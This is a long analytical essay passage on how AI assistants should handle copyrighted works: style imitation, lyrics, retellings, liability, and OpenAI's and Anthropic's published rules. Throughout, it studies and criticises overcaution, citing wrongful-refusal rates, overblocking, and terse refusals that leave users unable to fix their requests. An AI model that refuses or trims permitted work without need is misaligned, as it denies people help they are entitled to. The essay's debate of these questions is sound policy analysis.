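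Chakrabarty and colleagues think Chhabria underestimated the danger to famous authors, because those authors sell a distinctive voice and the researchers' fine-tuned models could imitate it. Chhabria's view seems more plausible on the present evidence. Someone who buys the new Atwood book usually wants to know what Atwood has written. Some of its sales depend on her name, and the experiment removed names from the passages.

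Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup had dismissed the same worry in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the Mass Law Blog, he compared training a model to teaching "schoolchildren to write well", which also leads to more competing books but doesn't violate copyright. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing because a class of schoolchildren can't produce millions of books.

The US government has since taken Alsup's side. The Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September in the OpenAI litigation before Judge Stein. It argues that training is fair use and that authors may "build freely upon the ideas" in other people's work. It also rejects the dilution theory, citing Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department suggests that under this theory she would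 have owed him money whenever she published. The department is open about its interest in a strong American AI industry, and Stein does not have to follow its advice.

Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warns of a "flood of AI-generated books", and entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would come to worry about the company's models replacing them on Amazon. On the other side, the Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) also argues that competition is not infringement.

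The courts hadn't settled the matter by early December 2026. The Third Circuit's September ruling against Ross Intelligence involved a search tool that competed directly with Westlaw, a narrower harm than a flood of new works in the same genre. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors have sought permission to appeal. In another suit, against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, a judge will hear summary judgment arguments on 18 December, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

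### Should assistants refuse living creators' styles?

Because dilution concerns training, it can't make a poem about a bicycle unlawful. The case for refusing has to rest on something other than the legality of the output, and it might go like this:

1. An assistant can imitate a living creator well enough to satisfy people who would otherwise pay her.
2. It works so quickly and cheaply that the imitations will cost her a significant part of her income.
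3. A developer ought to prevent that loss, even where the imitations are lawful.
4. Refusing requests that name her would prevent much of the loss, at little cost to users.

The claim about quality is partly true. General readers accept imitations produced by prompting, at least in short passages, and image generators have evidently satisfied many people.

Imitating a writer's style with AI is clearly cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, though someone would still have to edit the raw text into a book. Their writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Neither this experiment nor the *Times* quiz measured sales, so they don't show whether imitation reduces authors' or artists' income. The claim that it does is most believable for commissioned work such as pet portraits, where the client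 mainly wants a certain look, and least believable for novelists with devoted readers.

The two sides disagree most about what a developer ought to prevent. The traditional reply is that people have always been free to learn from others' styles, as Didion learned from Hemingway and he learned from others. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that people read while AI systems copy. That may be a good reason to make developers pay for the books they train on, but it doesn't explain why an assistant should refuse to write the user's poem once the training is done. If the developer has paid for the books, the objection no longer applies, even though the assistant can still imitate the author.

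The argument from scale is harder to answer. A rule that worked when an imitator needed years of practice may work badly when anybody can produce a hundred imitations in a morning. Still, a right to one's own style would be difficult to confine to machines. The Authors Alliance warns in its brief, as quoted by Kang, that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Such a right could also be used against young writers who sound like the writers they admire.

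The last premise is the weakest. A user who isn't allowed to name the photographer can describe the golden light instead, and Chakrabarty and colleagues, who favour blocking imitations other than parodies, concede that users can get around the block by rephrasing. Assistants also refuse some permitted requests. When OpenAI let ChatGPT refuse image requests, in addition to the filters around the generator, wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4% on deliberately difficult prompts and from 0.4% to 0.7% on prompts that resembled everyday use. Those figures cover the whole image policy, so the rates for the artist rule alone may be higher or lower.

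The argument gives a developer reason to be careful about imitation in bulk and about work that would take a particular person's commissions, but it doesn't justify refusing every request that names a living creator. A developer may also have a selfish reason for caution, since a court that accepted dilution might treat a company more leniently if its models declined to imitate individual authors. Declining for that reason would be a business decision made under legal uncertainty, so the assistant shouldn't tell the user that her request is illegal.

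### Keeping the manner and leaving the rest

The assistant can comply in full with most single requests, as long as it writes something new that has the poet's stylistic traits but none of her recognisable lines. It doesn't need to add a caveat about copyright. If the user plans to publish the poem, the assistant might suggest calling it "after" the poet, so that nobody thinks she wrote it.

A request for a scene with the living novelist's detective calls for more judgement. If the user wants a page for her own amusement, the assistant can write a short new scene with new dialogue, because it is unlikely to harm the novelist and has a fair chance of counting as fair use. If she mentions selling the story, the assistant should offer to invent another inspector with the same gloomy temperament but a new name, history and set of habits, since changing only the name wouldn't be enough. The assistant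 should also tell her what it has changed, because she asked for the novelist's detective.

The same approach works for the sequel. The assistant can discuss where the story might go and sketch a few plot turns, but a chapter-by-chapter outline meant for publication needs the author's permission. For the picture, it can draw the dog under an enormous sky and put a creature it has invented in the forest.

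Quantity and labelling can change the answer even when each piece is harmless. Suppose the bicycle user asks for 40 more poems to sell online as the poet's lost early work. The assistant should refuse to help pass them off as the poet's, because that would deceive buyers even if copyright law allowed it. If the user wants to sell the poems under her own name, the assistant can help, preferably by also suggesting subjects and forms the poet has never used. Forty poems that are all set in a kitchen and end on a question would compete with the poet's next book and wouldn't sound much like the user.

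## The case for graded compliance and the objections to it

The argument for sometimes answering in part has five steps:

1. An assistant often can't know whether fulfilling a request is lawful.
2. Both possible mistakes are costly. An unlawful answer can harm the creator, and a needless refusal harms the user.
3. The harm from an unlawful answer grows with the amount of protected expression in it.
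4. A partial answer can give the user most of what she wants while reproducing much less.
5. So when a request is in real doubt, a partial answer is often better than either a full answer or a refusal.

### Testing the premises

The uncertainty is the easiest part of the case to accept. Szpunar's opinion runs to 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, as Rijo notes, but Szpunar warned that his view on some of the issues was only provisional. Even if courts settled every rule, an assistant would still not know who the user is or what she plans to do with the text.

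Refusing does real harm, but the harm is hard to measure because nobody records the essays and songs that people gave up on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation lists artists who have made new work with generative AI, including Nettrice Gaskins, whose portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler hangs in San Francisco's airport. Those examples show that AI tools can help people create things, but not how much creative work cautious assistants prevent.

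On the other side, the music publishers' *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a chain of businesses that depend on lyrics. The publishers license lyrics to aggregators such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to search engines and lyrics sites. A user who gets the lyrics from Claude doesn't need any of these businesses, but the size of the loss is unclear. When Judge Lee refused to block Anthropic's training in March 2025, she observed that the publishers had not identified a single lost licensing deal (quoted in Sookman, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, 2025). She was discussing training, so her remark doesn't show that printing lyrics is harmless.

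She also found that money damages could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. If that is true of answers as well as training, it is a reason to lean slightly towards helping, because a publisher that wins in court is compensated and a student whom an assistant wrongly refused is not. However, songwriters who can't afford to sue would also go uncompensated.

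The third premise is generally true, but one line can be the heart of a song, and a short answer doesn't make unlawful access to an article lawful. American damages also don't closely track the amount copied. A copyright owner can often choose damages that the court sets for each work infringed, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a company could owe as much for copying half a lyric as for copying all of it.

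The fourth premise holds for people who want information and fails for those who need the exact wording.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these premises combine. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a full answer is worth 10 to the user and does 40 worth of harm if it infringes. A partial answer keeps 70% of the value and carries 20% of the infringement risk. Refusing gains nothing and risks nothing. If p is the probability that the full answer infringes, the expected results are:

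- full compliance: 10 − 40p
- partial compliance: 7 − (0.2 × 40p), or 7 − 8p
- refusal: 0

Full and partial compliance are equally good when 10 − 40p = 7 − 8p, so p = 3/32, or about 9%. Partial compliance and refusal are equally good when 7 − 8p = 0, so p = 7/8, or about 88%. Full compliance is therefore best when p is below about 9%, partial compliance when p is between about 9% and 88%, and refusal when p is above that.

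| Probability of infringement | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 | 7 − 0.16 = 6.84 | 0 | Full |
| 0.30 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 | 0 | Partial |
| 0.95 | 10 − 38 = −28 | 7 − 7.6 = −0.6 | 0 | Refusal |

An assistant that could only comply or refuse would have to refuse any request with more than a 25% chance of infringing, because above that point the expected value of complying, 10 − 40p, is negative. At 30%, it would refuse even though a partial answer has an expected value of 4.6.

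The thresholds move a long way when the numbers change:

| Change | Full is best | Partial is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 9% | 9% to 88% | Above 88% |
| The harm is 400 instead of 40 | Below 1% | 1% to 9% | Above 9% |
| The harm is 10 instead of 40 | Below 38% | Above 38% | Never |
| A partial answer keeps only 15% of the value | Below 25% | Never | Above 25% |
| A partial answer keeps 95% of the value and 2% of the risk | Below about 1% | Above about 1% | Never |

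In the fourth row, the user needs the exact wording, so a partial answer is almost useless to her and still carries some risk. The last row resembles a summary of the pool article.

These results follow from a general condition. Let V be the value of a full answer and L the harm, and suppose a partial answer keeps a share k of the value and a share r of the risk. The partial answer beats a full answer when p is above (1 − k)V / ((1 − r)L), and it beats a refusal when p is below kV / (rL). Both can be true only if k is greater than r, so partial compliance is worth considering only when it keeps a larger share of the value than of the risk. This test is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of the harm. Cutting a poem from 20 lines to 10 at random probably fails the test, since most readers value half a poem at much less than half the whole. Replacing the poem with a discussion that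 quotes two lines will often pass.

The calculation also assigns every refusal a value of zero, although a refusal that redirects the user can help her. If sending her to a licensed site is worth 2 to her and carries no risk, partial compliance is better only while p is below about 63%, because above that 7 − 8p is less than 2. A good redirection is therefore a reason to decline at a somewhat lower p, as long as the user can get what she needs from it.

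### Whose loss counts

So far the harm of 40 has belonged to nobody in particular, and the right answer can depend on whose it is.

The creator usually loses very little from one answer. Someone who reads a lyric in a chat might otherwise have earned a lyrics site a fraction of a cent in advertising, some of which would have reached the songwriter. The loss becomes serious when many people do the same, or when one user publishes the answer.

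The company could face much larger damages. In their second suit against Anthropic, the music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion over 20,000 works, or about $150,000 per work. If a developer feared damages on that scale and set the harm at 4,000, full compliance would stop being best at a probability of about 0.1% and refusal would be best above about 0.9%, so an assistant using those numbers would refuse nearly every doubtful request.

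Most infringing answers never lead to a lawsuit, so a developer might discount its legal exposure by the chance that somebody sues. But Universal Music can afford investigators and lawyers that a self-published poet can't, so a developer that considered only its legal exposure would protect Universal's songs carefully and give the poet's work away.

Adding the company's damages to the creator's loss would also count some of the same harm twice, since damages mostly move money from the company to the creator. Litigation costs, however, are considerable and are lost for good. It makes more sense to choose the grade by weighing the creator's loss against the user's, and to treat legal exposure as a separate business constraint. A developer may reasonably decline a legal risk that would be worth taking for everyone else.

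An answer may also expose the user to legal risk. If she publishes a lyric or a close paraphrase that an assistant gave her, the copyright owner can sue her, and she may have assumed that anything the assistant wrote was safe to use. One of the main disputes in the American lyrics case is whether a user is already liable when she asks for the text.

### Who is responsible for an answer

American courts generally hold someone directly liable for copying only if that person's own conduct caused the copy, a requirement known as volitional conduct. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude for a lyric is the direct infringer. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic also says it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and has strengthened them.

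The most favorable comparison for Anthropic is between Claude and a library photocopier. If a visitor uses the photocopier to copy a whole novel, the visitor made the copy. But the visitor also brought the novel to the machine, while a person who asks Claude for a song may provide only the title, and Claude supplies all the words.

The publishers' reply relies on that difference. Under a Ninth Circuit precedent about the property website Zillow, a company acts volitionally if, for example, it exercised control over the copying or selected the material. The publishers argue that Anthropic did so when it chose what to train Claude on, and that automation doesn't change this, because Anthropic designed the system for its own profit. They say in the *Motion* that blaming users would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control".

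That description fits a user who asked for a new song and received somebody else's chorus, but not one who typed "give me the lyrics" to a hit. The publishers' evidence for all 499 songs consists of direct requests like the second. They answer those cases better with their point about control, since even a user who asks for a lyric doesn't decide whether Claude will print it, summarise it or decline.

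In the United States, if the user is the direct infringer, a rights holder would normally try to hold the company responsible for helping her or profiting from her infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' claims of that kind in March 2025 because they hadn't shown that any user had infringed. She allowed revised versions in October. Since then, the Supreme Court has narrowed this secondary liability in a case about the internet provider Cox, and music companies have retreated from such claims in several suits, AI Musicpreneur reports. The publishers have dropped theirs in the 499-song case. If Judge Lee accepts Anthropic's argument about users, that case may have no claim left that would hold the company liable for the lyrics users asked for.

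The Munich court rejected the same defence. OpenAI argued that the user was responsible as the creator of the output, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court replied that the prompts were simple, while OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, designed the models and was responsible for what they memorised. The result could be different when a user works hard to defeat a safeguard, because the prompt would no longer be simple. The ruling does not excuse what users do afterwards, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA also wants licence fees when users make the output available to the public.

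Szpunar proposed a more general rule for press articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing uses if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

A service designed to answer news questions by reworking articles would probably fall under the business-model rule. Memorised lyrics look more like a failure of prevention. In a filing that TorrentFreak quotes, Anthropic once described them as "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'". If a court applied Szpunar's approach to lyrics, calling them a bug wouldn't be enough. Anthropic would have to show that its safeguards worked, though probably not that they worked perfectly.

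In Szpunar's view, effective guardrails help relieve the provider of responsibility, but in the American case the publishers use them as evidence of volition, as PayAuthors notes. Szpunar's approach gives developers a better incentive, because a company shouldn't be worse off for trying to prevent copying. The publishers' inference is still fair as evidence, since a company that can stop an answer has some control over it.

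The most sensible way to divide responsibility is by the source of the text. The provider should be responsible for protected text that comes from the model's memory or from a search, because the provider built the system that supplied it. When the user pastes in a chapter and asks for a close paraphrase, she bears much more of the responsibility because she chose the material. In either case, she is responsible for what she later publishes.

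None of this much changes the case for a partial answer. If Judge Lee decides that users are the infringers, Anthropic will owe less, but the songwriter will lose just as much.

### A model is no judge

It seems presumptuous to let an assistant estimate the probability that something infringes copyright, because it hears only the user, while a judge hears both sides, examines evidence and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Nobody could check most of the assistant's estimates, because hardly any of its answers will ever come before a court.

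But refusing outright and complying in full also depend on a guess about the law. A developer whose assistant always refuses to retell a chapter has guessed that the retelling is too risky for every chapter of every book. The assistant's task is closer to that of editors and librarians, who decide how much to quote or copy without deciding anyone's liability.

Graded compliance also doesn't need precise estimates. With the numbers in the worked example, a partial answer is best whether the probability of infringement is 15% or 80%. Mistakes matter near the 9% threshold, and they aren't equally serious. If an assistant gives a partial answer when the real probability is 2%, it loses 2.36 (9.2 minus 6.84). If it gives a full answer when the probability is 30%, it loses 6.6.

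We can use these figures to calculate how accurately an assistant must judge risk for sorting requests to be better than answering them all in part. Suppose half of a developer's requests have a 2% probability of infringing and half have 30%. An assistant that gives every request a partial answer scores 5.72 on average. One that sorts them perfectly, giving full answers to the safer half, scores 6.9. If it misjudges both kinds equally often, sorting remains better until it gets about 26% of requests wrong. Above that error rate, the assistant should give every request a partial answer.

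Nobody knows whether current assistants can judge legality that well, since there is no agreed set of right answers to compare theirs with. They should therefore be asked to judge things they can observe. An assistant can tell fairly well how many words it is about to reproduce, whether the user supplied them and whether she is discussing them. It can't tell how the Ninth Circuit would weigh the fourth fair use factor, so its instructions shouldn't require it to try.

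### Predictable rules

People can plan around a fixed limit even if they dislike it. With grading, a teacher might get eight lines of a poem on Monday and two on Tuesday because she phrased the request differently. A rights holder also can't easily check whether an assistant is following a policy of "as much as the discussion needs".

In the example above, the fixed rule does worse than perfect sorting by 1.18 per request, so predictability would have to be worth at most that much to justify the rule. It may be worth more to some users. A publisher preparing a thousand worksheets with an assistant may prefer a strict, constant limit to a generous one that sometimes changes.

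The most troubling part of this objection is about fairness. A graduate student knows to mention that she is writing a critical essay, while a 14-year-old with the same assignment may just paste in the question. If the assistant quotes more text for the graduate student, it rewards her for knowing the right words, and it gives the same reward to someone who lies about writing an essay.

Developers can reduce the problem without going back to the same limit for everyone. They can publish what affects the grade and test whether rewording a request changes the answer. The assistant can also tell the user what would make a difference: "I've quoted two lines. If you're analysing the rhyme, I can quote more if you tell me which part." This gives the 14-year-old the information the graduate student already had. It also helps a user who lies about his purpose, but the extra lines are of little use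 to him if he wants the whole poem, as long as the assistant keeps track of what it has already quoted.

### One mistake, a million times

If a developer trains a mistake into an assistant, everyone who makes that kind of request gets the same wrong answer, whereas a librarian who misjudges a request gives too much or too little help to one reader.

The mistakes are also correlated. Suppose a million people ask for something whose legality depends on a single unsettled point of law, with a 30% chance that the courts will decide it against the developer. Either all the answers are lawful or they all infringe. On the figures in the worked example, full answers would gain 10 million in total if the courts ruled for the developer and lose 30 million if they ruled against it.

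This objection is strong against full compliance in doubtful cases but much weaker against grading. If partial answers do a fifth of the harm, they gain 7 million when the courts approve and lose only 1 million when they don't. At this scale, a developer that can't tolerate the bad outcome has more reason to answer in part than a single person would.

Scale also matters for fair use, which depends partly on what would happen if a use became widespread, and a popular assistant can make that happen.

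Overcautious mistakes also repeat across users. If an assistant wrongly treats every discussion of a lyric as a request to copy it, a million students get worse help with their essays. A developer can correct either kind of mistake for everyone with one update, but only after learning about it. Overcautious mistakes probably last longer than permissive ones, because rights holders complain about copying and can sue, while students mostly go elsewhere.

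### Lawful answers that users never see

The hardest objection to answer is that private caution can prevent people from doing things that courts would have allowed. On online platforms, this is called overblocking. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal asked YouTube to take it down, and YouTube did. Lenz objected, and YouTube restored it some weeks later. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send such demands.

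Lenz knew that her video had been removed, and she had a legal procedure for getting it back. A user whose assistant leaves out part of a lawful answer has no such procedure, and won't know there is anything to object to unless the assistant mentions the omission.

Users also have no say in the rules. Anthropic's agreement with the publishers to keep its guardrails affects people who want lyrics for parody or criticism, none of whom took part in the negotiations. If every developer had already blocked the mash-ups that Judge Lee thinks might be fair use, courts would have little output to consider, and users would have lost something that may well be lawful without a judge ever ruling on it.

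The law can encourage developers to block too much. Loeb & Loeb explain that Judge Lee treated Anthropic's guardrails as plausible evidence of knowledge because they let the company analyse prompts and answers. To avoid that kind of knowledge, a developer might monitor less or block anything that looks like a lyric, neither of which would help a critic who wants to quote four lines.

Caution can even change the law. Copyright scholars have long warned that when people buy licences they don't need, the licences become evidence of a market, and courts may then treat unlicensed use as harming it. The publishers already cite their training licences with the AI companies Udio and Klay Vision as evidence of such a market. If developers started paying for two-line quotations in AI answers, even though fair use would have covered them, a critic who quoted two lines without paying might find it harder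 to defend herself.

Licensing could also leave the decision to a few large firms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that only a handful of AI companies could afford the deals, and only a few copyright owners could offer them on a useful scale. The European Copyright Society warned the EU judges that a rash ruling could push Europe towards paying multinationals for licensed AI services without settling creators' consent or their share of the money. Both were writing mainly about broader AI and copyright rules, but a developer that pays for permission to quote would have the same advantage over a small competitor that can't.

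Grading reduces overblocking compared with refusing every doubtful request, because the user gets at least part of a lawful answer. It increases overblocking when the assistant would otherwise have answered in full. If a student receives two lines when she was entitled to eight, that is still overrefusal, though its politeness may make it harder to notice.

Developers can limit the damage in a few ways. When they estimate the chance of infringement, they should include the chance that fair use or another exception applies. The assistant should say when it has held something back, and it should change its answer when the user supplies a good reason. Developers should loosen their limits when courts rule in users' favour as readily as they tighten them after losing. If Judge Lee holds that some mash-ups are fair use, legal uncertainty will no longer justify trimming those mash-ups.

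## What developers' published rules ask of their models

A developer can't review doubtful requests one at a time, so it has to tell its model in advance how to treat them. OpenAI publishes much of this guidance in the Model Spec, a long document with sample answers. Anthropic's constitution serves the same purpose for Claude, though it relies more on describing good character than on rules. Both documents show what the company thinks a good answer looks like, but neither settles how much of a song or a chapter an assistant may reproduce.

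### One sentence and two examples

OpenAI has had a rule about creators since its first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Respect creators and their rights" as one of six rules, alongside complying with the law and protecting privacy.

In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, the one-sentence rule is that the assistant must "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. In the first of two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that isn't in the public domain. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to give the full lyrics and asks, "Would you like an analysis of the key themes?" In the disapproved answer, it starts printing the first verse. In the second example, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. The assistant's approved answer is that it can't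 bypass paywalls, and it then asks what the user wants to know.

This short rule has the highest authority OpenAI can give it. The company ranks instructions in five levels:

- Root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users
- Developer: instructions from companies that build their own products on the model
- User: instructions from the person typing
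- Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies some swearing

The creators' rule is at Root level, so neither a user nor a company building an app can switch it off. But "Respect intellectual property rights" isn't precise enough to settle how closely a model may retell chapter three of a novel, because the extent of the novelist's rights is itself in doubt. The model has to get the answer elsewhere, perhaps from more detailed policies, since OpenAI acknowledges that the public text may not include every detail.

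The rule's root status matters most to people who have permission. Suppose a karaoke company has licensed 5,000 songs and builds an app on OpenAI's model. It can't instruct the model to ignore songwriters' rights. But it can tell the model about its licences, which changes how the rule applies, because printing a licensed lyric doesn't violate anybody's rights. A model that has learned mainly from an example of a flat refusal may well miss the distinction between overriding the rule and supplying relevant facts.

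The approved lyrics answer isn't much of an alternative either, because an analysis of themes doesn't help someone who wants to sing along. It is a refusal with an offer attached rather than a redirection. OpenAI does better elsewhere in the same document. When a user asks for a steamy story, the approved answer says that it can't be explicit and then begins a milder one, which is partial compliance with an honest disclosure. When a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful, the approved answer quotes a single line, labels it and criticises it. Either pattern would suit lyrics, and the second is close to what the law of quotation requires.

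### Text the user pastes in

Under the first Model Spec, the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse text that users supplied, whatever the other rules required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a great rule" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

By October 2025 OpenAI had slightly narrowed its exception for reworking text that users supply. The assistant should comply with "limited requests" to translate, paraphrase, summarise or otherwise transform text that the user has directly provided, even if it would normally withhold the result. A title or a link doesn't count as providing the text, and the assistant may not fill in missing parts. A student who pastes in the first verse of a song can have it translated, but the assistant may not supply the second verse.

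OpenAI's main reason for the exception is that transforming text a user already has adds little to the user's ability to do harm. This reasoning works well for dangerous information, since a translated recipe for poison is no more dangerous than the original. It works less well for copyright. If a website owner pastes in a rival's article, the assistant can give him something he didn't have, a reworded version that would hurt the rival if he published it as his own.

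OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the rights to whatever they paste, because its terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights. It handles misuse outside the model, for example by monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports. This is sensible because one request to reword an article is almost no evidence of misuse, and only the company can see stronger evidence, such as 400 of these requests in a day from the same account.

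It isn't entirely clear whether the exception covers copyright, because it overrides only the policies on "restricted or sensitive content". Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists information hazards and personal data as restricted content and treats creators' rights as a separate rule. On that reading, a pasted lyric might fall outside the exception. The creators' rule and the exception are both at Root level, and OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two Root principles conflict. The more natural reading is that the exception does cover copyright, since the instruction to assume that users have the necessary "rights and permissions" suggests that it was written with copyright in mind. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a few words, which would help a student whose assistant refuses to translate a pasted lyric.

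### Lyrics and paywalled articles

Mowshowitz objected in his review of the first version that its two examples, which also concerned a song and a paywalled article, were "importantly distinct". He had found the complete lyrics of "Ghostbusters" online in five seconds, whereas the article was by definition not freely available. He would have the assistant answer the song request with a link, but would allow it to give only the article's title, perhaps a one-sentence takeaway, and not much more. He also asked how much reproduction is too much, and whether the answer depends on how else the user could get the text.

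A lyric isn't free to copy just because it's free to read, since lyrics sites may be paying for a licence that the assistant's developer doesn't have. But that makes his link a better answer than OpenAI's offer of an analysis. With the link, the user gets the words and, if the site is licensed, the songwriter gets paid, while the analysis does neither.

Mowshowitz is stricter about the article than he needs to be, because an assistant that has learned the facts legitimately can report all of them. His caution makes sense only when the assistant would have to bypass the paywall to learn what the article says, as in OpenAI's example. The paywall example is therefore about how the assistant obtains a text, unlike the lyrics example, which is about what it prints. A model that confused the two might refuse to discuss an article the user had pasted in because it was once behind a paywall.

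When OpenAI revised the document in 2025, Mowshowitz agreed that providing a song's full lyrics on request goes "too far", but he wanted to know how much description was acceptable. The October 2025 version doesn't specify this.

Mowshowitz also disliked how little the approved refusals explained. In the first version, OpenAI wrote that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule, but that this could sound preachy or accusing, so for now it was training the model to say "can't" with minimal details, though it was "not thrilled with this". He complained that a user who hears only "I can't do that" doesn't know how to fix the request. In copyright cases the user often can fix it, perhaps by pasting in the text, mentioning that she wrote it, or asking for only the two lines she needs, but a bare "can't" gives her no reason to try.

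### OpenAI's turn towards values

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Legally uncertain requests often create such situations.

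Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the parts of the spec that bear most on protected works. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use the conversation, stored memories and other evidence to infer what a person wants. Under that guidance, a novelist who has spent an hour adapting her own chapter for radio should get a close paraphrase more easily than a stranger who names a bestseller. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, such as a songwriter whose song is requested in a conversation she takes no part in. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

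OpenAI's Model Spec has changed less than its new headings suggest. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The ranking of instructions is essentially the same, and the values are still rules of action. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of Root rules. That helps with piracy, but it gives a model no guidance on a mash-up that one judge thinks might be fair use and no court has yet ruled on.

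The new text may make it easier for the model to ask questions. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. In October 2025, OpenAI's section on illicit behaviour told the assistant to assume good intentions when a user's purpose was unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This made sense because dishonest users would lie and honest ones would feel accused. But an assistant can ask about the task without questioning anyone's honesty. For example, it can ask "Which lines are you writing about?", as an editor would, and use the answer to decide how much to quote.

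Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers". Every consideration supports the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when considerations conflict. The older examples about creators' rights have the same fault, since hardly anyone thinks an assistant should print a whole copyrighted song for no stated purpose or bypass a paywall. The table applies the October 2025 rules to some harder requests.

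| Request | What the October 2025 rules require |
|---|---|
| The full lyrics of a song in copyright | Decline and offer something else |
| The full lyrics of "Amazing Grace" | Give them, since the hymn is in the public domain |
| A translation of a lyric the user has pasted in | Translate it, if the exception covers copyright |
| The next verse of that lyric | Decline to supply it |
| Four lines, to discuss how they rhyme | Unclear |
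| A parody that keeps the original's first line | Unclear |
| A 1,500-word retelling of one chapter | Unclear |

Examples for each of the last three rows would teach a model more than another example of an obvious refusal. OpenAI might hesitate to publish them because a rights holder could quote an approved four-line answer in court.

### Anthropic's approach

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Anthropic still has quite specific requirements for refusals. Claude must avoid needless ones and make clear when it is holding something back.

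If a student asks for a complete lyric, this means Claude shouldn't refuse to discuss the song at all, and it shouldn't print three of the four verses as if they were the whole lyric. Under OpenAI's creators' rule, refusing to discuss the song would be hard to fault except on the general ground that the assistant should try to be helpful.

Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers commits it to keeping its guardrails, so what Claude does with lyrics doesn't depend on its judgement alone. A filter can stop a parody however well Claude has weighed the case for it. OpenAI's main document is also incomplete, since the company's refusal to imitate living artists appeared in the system card for an image generator. Someone who wants to know how a product treats protected works therefore needs to read more than either company's main document.

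### Rules against judgement

OpenAI favours written rules because, it says, working out answers from general principles on the fly, though often possible in theory, is hard in practice and makes a model's behaviour less predictable. Mowshowitz adds that a published rule lets outsiders see whether a bad answer was a mistake or the company's policy. Anyone can use OpenAI's published example to show that ChatGPT shouldn't print a whole protected lyric, but if it refuses to quote one line, nobody can show that OpenAI meant it to do otherwise.

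A rule can also be more even-handed than judgement, but only if a model can apply it without much interpretation, as with a fixed limit on quotation. "Respect creators" is worded as a rule but needs so much interpretation that two models could both follow it and still respond differently to every request marked "unclear" in the table.

People who favour judgement usually cite public-domain works, parodies and licensed users, since a strict rule is likely to handle all three badly, but these cases don't support judgement equally well.

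A better rule would handle most requests for public-domain text. A developer can write the relevant dates and countries into the model's instructions, and OpenAI's lyrics example is already limited to songs still in copyright. The model needs to use judgement only when the dates are missing or the user's country is unknown.

A model needs evidence to tell whether a user holds a licence, and its own judgement can't supply much of it. Under OpenAI's exception for pasted text, the model can handle many of these cases without deciding whom to believe. A licensee normally has the lyrics and can paste them in, and falsely claiming a licence doesn't help someone get them from the model's memory.

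Parody especially requires judgement. A parodist may need the most famous line of a song, and how much more she needs depends on the joke, so no single word limit suits every parody. A developer also can't exempt everything a user calls a parody, because people would then use the label to get a song's full lyrics.

OpenAI could use its five levels to combine the two approaches. It could keep a narrow rule at Root that forbids the model to reproduce all or most of a protected work from memory without permission. Limits on shorter quotations could be Guidelines, which context can displace, so the model could quote a few more lines for criticism or parody without anybody having to argue with it. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. Clever users would sometimes persuade the model to quote a few lines they didn't need,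 but that seems bearable because the Root rule would still protect the rest of the work.

### Do models follow their own rules?

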